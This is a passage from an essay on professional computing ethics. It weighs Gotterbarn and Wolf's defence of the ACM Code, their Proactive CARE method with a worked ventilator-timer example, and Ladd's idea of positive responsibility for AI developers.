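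They are right about the examples, because a company's misconduct does not show that a code for individual members has failed. But their answer does not refute the proposal. A code for individuals could still include a principle of working towards equality, and under Principle 1.1 members should already give more attention to the less advantaged. Seth's wider argument is also aimed at people rather than firms. On ICTworks, Seth describes a book that calls on designers, engineers, managers and students to organise collectively so that their work does not create or amplify injustice. In *Whose Side are Ethics Codes On?*, Washington and Kuo (2020) raise the related concern that the moral authority of data ethics codes depends on the assumption that they serve a unified society. If society is divided, a professional who wants to serve the public good may have to take a side, and Seth would want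 the Code to specify which one.

### Has the law filled the gap since 2019?

Mittelstadt wrote that one could call the principles-based approach a success if AI ethics led to a unified legal framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data AI systems process. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most important attempt at a unified framework so far. For high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, it requires companies to manage risks, document their systems and provide for human oversight, and authorities can fine those that do not. But the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

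Even in full force, the Act will meet only part of the test. It provides some accountability and places the main burden on organisations, as Mittelstadt wanted, but it does not license developers or create a general duty to put users' interests ahead of shareholders'. An engineer who finds a fault in a high-risk system will have a better argument to take to a manager, because the company could be fined for ignoring the fault. If the manager ignores the fault anyway, the engineer will still have no licence at stake and no professional board to turn to.

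## How does Gotterbarn think the Code can change what developers do?

Gotterbarn conceded the point about penalties twenty years before Mittelstadt made it, while defending an earlier document, the Software Engineering Code of Ethics. He chaired the task force for that code, which the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society approved in 1998. In *How the New Software Engineering Code of Ethics Affects You*, Gotterbarn (1999) wrote that there were "no realistic sanctions" for violating the code because software engineers don't have to belong to any society to practise.

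He also expected that code to educate managers, legislators and the public as well as engineers. An engineer whose manager wanted to skip the tests could cite it as "counterpressure". If enough customers and companies came to expect compliance, courts might treat a violation as negligence, and firms that ignored the code would lose business. Some organisations had already adopted it, including Britain's Royal Mail and a Siemens software centre in Bangalore. But a general expectation of compliance was slow to form. As late as 2019, Mittelstadt wrote that software engineering had no agreed standard of care.

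Gotterbarn also explained why software engineers needed a code of their own. Everyone owes other people honesty and fairness, and all professionals owe extra care to those who depend on their skills. Each profession also has duties specific to its work, such as the duty in the Software Engineering Code to test and debug software adequately. A code that covers only integrity and justice does not help developers decide whether a program is ready for release. In *Not All Codes Are Created Equal*, also from 1999, Gotterbarn presented the new code as the profession's rejection of the excuse that "all software has bugs."

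Some reviewers of the drafts felt powerless to comply because, they said, only a project manager could ensure an appropriate method on every project. Others wanted stricter wording. One clause made engineers responsible for reporting "significant" errors, and most reviewers wanted to delete "significant" so that nobody could admit to finding many errors but claim that none was significant.

### Are codes too general to use?

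In *Computer Ethics in the Undergraduate Curriculum*, Gotterbarn and Miller (2004) addressed the complaint that codes are too general. They granted that codes often seem so, that their rules can appear to conflict, and that students may find them boring. They also agreed that nobody could apply the Software Engineering Code mechanically. They responded by showing how to use the code in three cases.

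In one case, George Babbage manages quality control for an experimental jet fighter's software. Simulations showed that the plane could become unstable and crash. The software has since been patched and passes every test, but George suspects a deeper design flaw. His superiors want him to approve a test flight and hint that they may fire him if he refuses.

Under the Software Engineering Code, an engineer needs a "well-founded belief" that a program is safe before approving it. Gotterbarn and Miller conclude that George should not sign. They also consider the people under the flight path, who have not agreed to take a risk as the test pilot has. But the "well-founded" standard is a problem for George too, because he has apparently given his superiors little evidence. So Gotterbarn and Miller suggest a short delay for further tests, which might confirm the flaw or convince George that the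 plane is safe.

This answers the complaint well. The phrase is general, but it replaces a choice between loyalty and safety with a question about evidence, which engineers know how to handle. Still, two people with years of practice in ethics did the analysis, and a programmer reading the clause alone might not take it as far.

In another case, a consultant called Leikessa Jones offers a toy company several levels of security for its personnel database. The company picks the cheapest, which Jones thinks would expose medical records and salaries. According to Gotterbarn and Miller, she should not have offered an option she considered inadequate, just as an engineer should not include shoddy materials among the choices for a bridge. She could best have prevented the dilemma when she was deciding which options to offer.

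### Why do well-meaning developers cause harm?

Gotterbarn returned to such missed moments in a June 2020 online talk with Marty Wolf, then his co-chair on the ACM's ethics committee. In *Leveraging the ACM Code Of Ethics against ethical snake oil*, Gotterbarn and Wolf (2020) asked why there is still so much bad software when most developers want to do good work. They blamed two habits of thought and the complexity of the work.

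Gotterbarn and Wolf call the first the "Fatal Premise", citing the software writer Tom DeMarco. A developer reasons that evil people do evil things, that "I am a good person", and that ethics therefore needs no attention. The second is "framing out", which means defining a problem so narrowly that it leaves out some of the people affected. Programmers do this easily because they finish large tasks by dividing them into small ones. Managers then reward what Gotterbarn and Wolf call "competent completion", where a project counts as a success if it meets its specification.

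Gotterbarn (2001) described an example in *Informatics and Professional Responsibility*. A programmer wrote software to move a heavy X-ray device up and down a pole above a table, and it reached every position accurately. A technician later told a patient to get off the table, then set the device to table-top height. The patient had not heard, and the device crushed the patient to death. Gotterbarn thought the programmer had treated the job like a crossword puzzle, which has no consequences once it is solved. Someone who had pictured the room might have required an extra confirmation before the device moved all the way down.

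The diagnosis fits this case well, and Gotterbarn and Wolf cite psychological research on self-deception to support their claim that the Fatal Premise is common. It fits Dieselgate badly, because Volkswagen's cheating was deliberate. For people whose employers want something bad, they suggest options between quietly resigning and leading a public protest, such as showing the company what it would gain by behaving well, or asking "Would the company get sued if somebody found out?" That question will persuade some managers, but not one who is confident that nobody will find out.

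### How does Proactive CARE work?

*Proactive CARE for Computing Professionals* (ACM, 2021) sets out a four-step method meant to get developers to consider the people they left out when they framed the problem. It has 29 questions under the headings Consider, Analyze, Review and Evaluate.

In their talk, Gotterbarn and Wolf suggested that employers ask applicants what would concern them about a timer that turns off a ventilator for three hours after 22 hours of continuous operation. The question is a good test of the method, but Gotterbarn and Wolf did not work through it, so the illustrative answers below are not theirs.

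The developer first *considers* who might be affected, who can act, whose expertise is missing and what the alternatives are. Some patients need a ventilator for only part of the day, while others would die within minutes if it stopped. The developer also has to find out what the timer is for, since the motor may need to cool down or doctors may want patients to practise breathing unaided. A cycle of 22 hours on and three hours off lasts 25 hours, so the shutdown would come an hour later each day and eventually fall in the middle of the night, when fewer staff are awake. The alternatives include a warning without a shutdown, a shutdown that a nurse has to confirm, and an automatic switch to a second ventilator.

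Next, the developer *analyses* each alternative by considering people's rights, the technical facts and the relevant principles of the Code. Principle 1.2, "Avoid harm", is a strong reason against the automatic shutdown. Principle 2.5 requires a thorough evaluation of risks, and a danger this serious "must be reported". Under Principle 2.6, a programmer who knows nothing about breathing support must admit it and bring in someone who does. The technical facts to check include whether the 22 hours start again after a power cut and whether anyone would hear the alarm in a patient's home.

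The third step is to *review* other obligations and limits. Medical device regulations apply, and under Principle 2.3 the developer should follow them. The developer may have no authority to change the specification, but can ask the person who wrote it to do so. If the motor does need to cool, another option is to schedule a change of machine while staff are present. The developer would then return to the first two steps to consider this new option.

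Finally, the developer *evaluates* the options, chooses one, explains the trade-offs to the people concerned and plans how to monitor the result. The best choice is probably a warning several hours ahead, with no automatic shutdown, so that a clinician decides when to disconnect the patient. However, busy staff may ignore the warning until the motor fails. The developer should therefore tell the hospital about the motor's limits, as Principle 1.3 on honesty requires, and later check how often staff put off the change.

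Most people would see the main danger without asking the 29 questions. The method is more useful for details such as patients at home or ignored warnings, though it doesn't guarantee that somebody will add 22 and three. It also takes time, and Gotterbarn and Wolf complain that businesses put technology first and look at ethical effects only if there is time, but "there is never time!"

### Making room for ethics at work

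They therefore want organisations to make time for this. A team would pick out the principles that matter for its project and write them into the planning document and the requirements. For the ventilator, one requirement might be that the machine never stops without a clinician's confirmation, and testers would check this like any other requirement.

Gotterbarn and Wolf also propose that employers ask applicants how they learn about the people who will use their software. Line managers would hold frequent performance reviews, separate from decisions about pay, and ask employees which stakeholders they had considered and whether anything about the system worried them. Regular reminders would replace the annual fifteen minutes of ethics training. Staff could raise concerns internally without retribution, and teams would make difficult decisions together, which "reduces the need for a Moral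 Hero".

These measures address the problems software workers described in the 2025 survey more directly than the Code does. A requirement gets a share of the budget and the testing schedule. But managers have to want the measures. Gotterbarn and Wolf argue that ethics pays, because proud employees stay longer and customers who trust a company need less advertising, though they give no figures.

Gotterbarn and Wolf had less patience with companies and institutes that keep writing new ethics codes for AI. They opened their talk by mocking the attitude that "No one has ever thought of this before" and that everyone should have their own standard. They also ridiculed "ethics theater", in which a company writes a list of values, hangs it on the wall and boasts about it. As leading figures behind the ACM Code, they had an obvious interest in people using it instead. Still, the Code covers AI to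 some extent, since the guidance to Principle 2.5 calls for extraordinary care with machine learning.

In *Closing the AI Responsibility Gap with the Code of Ethics*, Gotterbarn and Wolf (2024) wrote that the profession repeats old mistakes with each new alarm about computing ethics. After the "software crisis" of the 1960s, for example, it mostly tried technical remedies, and the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society did not publicly take up ethical standards for software engineering until the 1990s. Gotterbarn and Wolf also acknowledged that companies' interests are further from the good of society in AI than in earlier periods. Software that met its specification was good for business, whereas a product like ChatGPT may be profitable for OpenAI while it harms education or other firms. For AI, the technology that worries people most, this weakens their own argument that ethics pays.

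### Responsibility before anything goes wrong

The idea behind all these measures comes from the philosopher John Ladd. People often understand responsibility as blame, and after a failure they look for whoever caused it, or for an excuse. Ladd called this negative responsibility. Positive responsibility is about what people ought to do, given how their actions may affect others. Several people can have it at once, and they need not be close to the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* quotes Ladd as writing that responsibility is more commonly "indirect and remote".

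In the 2001 article, Gotterbarn illustrated the difference with an imaginary government accounting system. Joanne designs its screens for a consultant, Fred, who takes his instructions from a manager, Jim. The system meets every requirement, but the clerks have to jump between several screens to enter one paper form. They complain, and the government goes back to its old, wasteful system.

If responsibility means blame, all three have an excuse. Nobody gave Joanne the paper forms, Jim did not know the clerks' daily routine, and Fred built what Jim approved. So many people are partly at fault that none of them feels responsible. Under positive responsibility, all three should have made sure the clerks could use the system, and Fred is the most responsible because he knew how little Jim understood of the daily work. Fred should also prevent similar failures in future and try to persuade the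 government to reinstate the new system.

Gotterbarn and Wolf's 2024 paper applies this to AI. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for situations in which no human can be morally responsible or liable for what a machine does. Some philosophers think such a gap can be good, because blame hurts the person who receives it, and leaving a decision to a machine that decides as well as a human would spares someone that harm. Gotterbarn and Wolf reply that the debate is too concerned with blame. They argue that developers have duties before the system makes its first decision, and that talk of a gap gives them an excuse to neglect these duties. Their example of such an excuse is Google's initial reaction when the scholar Safiya Noble showed that its search suggestions reinforced racist stereotypes.

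Their example of doing better is a set of international police intelligence systems that one of them helped develop. The designers discussed the values behind their technical choices and worked out solutions to ethical problems before building anything. They added understandable logs that tied each change to a user and attached a "reliability tag" to every piece of data. With these tags, an analyst could treat an anonymous tip more cautiously than a court record.

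This is a sensible way to design a police database, although Gotterbarn and Wolf give no evidence that it reduced errors. They go too far in saying that positive responsibility could "even eliminate" the responsibility gap. Matthias was concerned with machines that learn, which may cause harm that careful developers could not have foreseen. Positive responsibility makes such harm less likely, but when it happens, the victim still needs to know who will answer for it.

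Ladd himself did not think that professional codes were the way to encourage responsibility. In *The Quest for a Code of Professional Ethics* (1980), he argued that imposing principles on others and calling the result ethics "contradicts the notion of ethics itself". Ethics presumes that people are autonomous and work out for themselves what is right, so an association cannot decide that for them by adopting a code.

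Gotterbarn's view of codes avoids part of this objection. He and Miller described the Software Engineering Code as "guidance, not an algorithm", and Proactive CARE consists of questions. But the ACM can expel members who violate its Code, which is the kind of imposition Ladd objected to. A developer could also accept positive responsibility without any code, but the Code helps in practice by reminding developers of things they might overlook and giving them something to cite when a manager disagrees.

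### Has anyone tested the method?

Gotterbarn's case depends on the difference between reading a code and using one. Gotterbarn and Miller found that some of their students had little enthusiasm for studying a code, but most became more interested when they used it to solve a realistic problem. This impression is encouraging for teachers, but it concerns students' interest and does not show that they made better decisions.

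The 2018 experiment does not settle the matter either, because its participants received dilemmas that someone else had already identified, and Proactive CARE is largely a method for noticing dilemmas. McNamara and colleagues asked what techniques might work if a code does not, and Proactive CARE is an obvious candidate.

However, no one seems to have published a trial of this method. The 2024 paper refers to *From the page to practice* for an account of it, but cites no results from that work. Gotterbarn and Wolf presented *From the page to practice* with Michael Kirkpatrick at the ETHICOMP conference in 2022. Gotterbarn does not appear to have published a direct reply to the 2018 experiment, and neither the 2020 talk nor the 2024 paper mentions it.

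A trial would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give student teams a specification with a hidden danger, something less obvious than the ventilator timer, and randomly assign half of them to use Proactive CARE. The other teams would spend the same time on an ordinary design review, because an extra hour of thought might help even without the Code. The researchers would then count how many teams in each group found the danger and changed the design.
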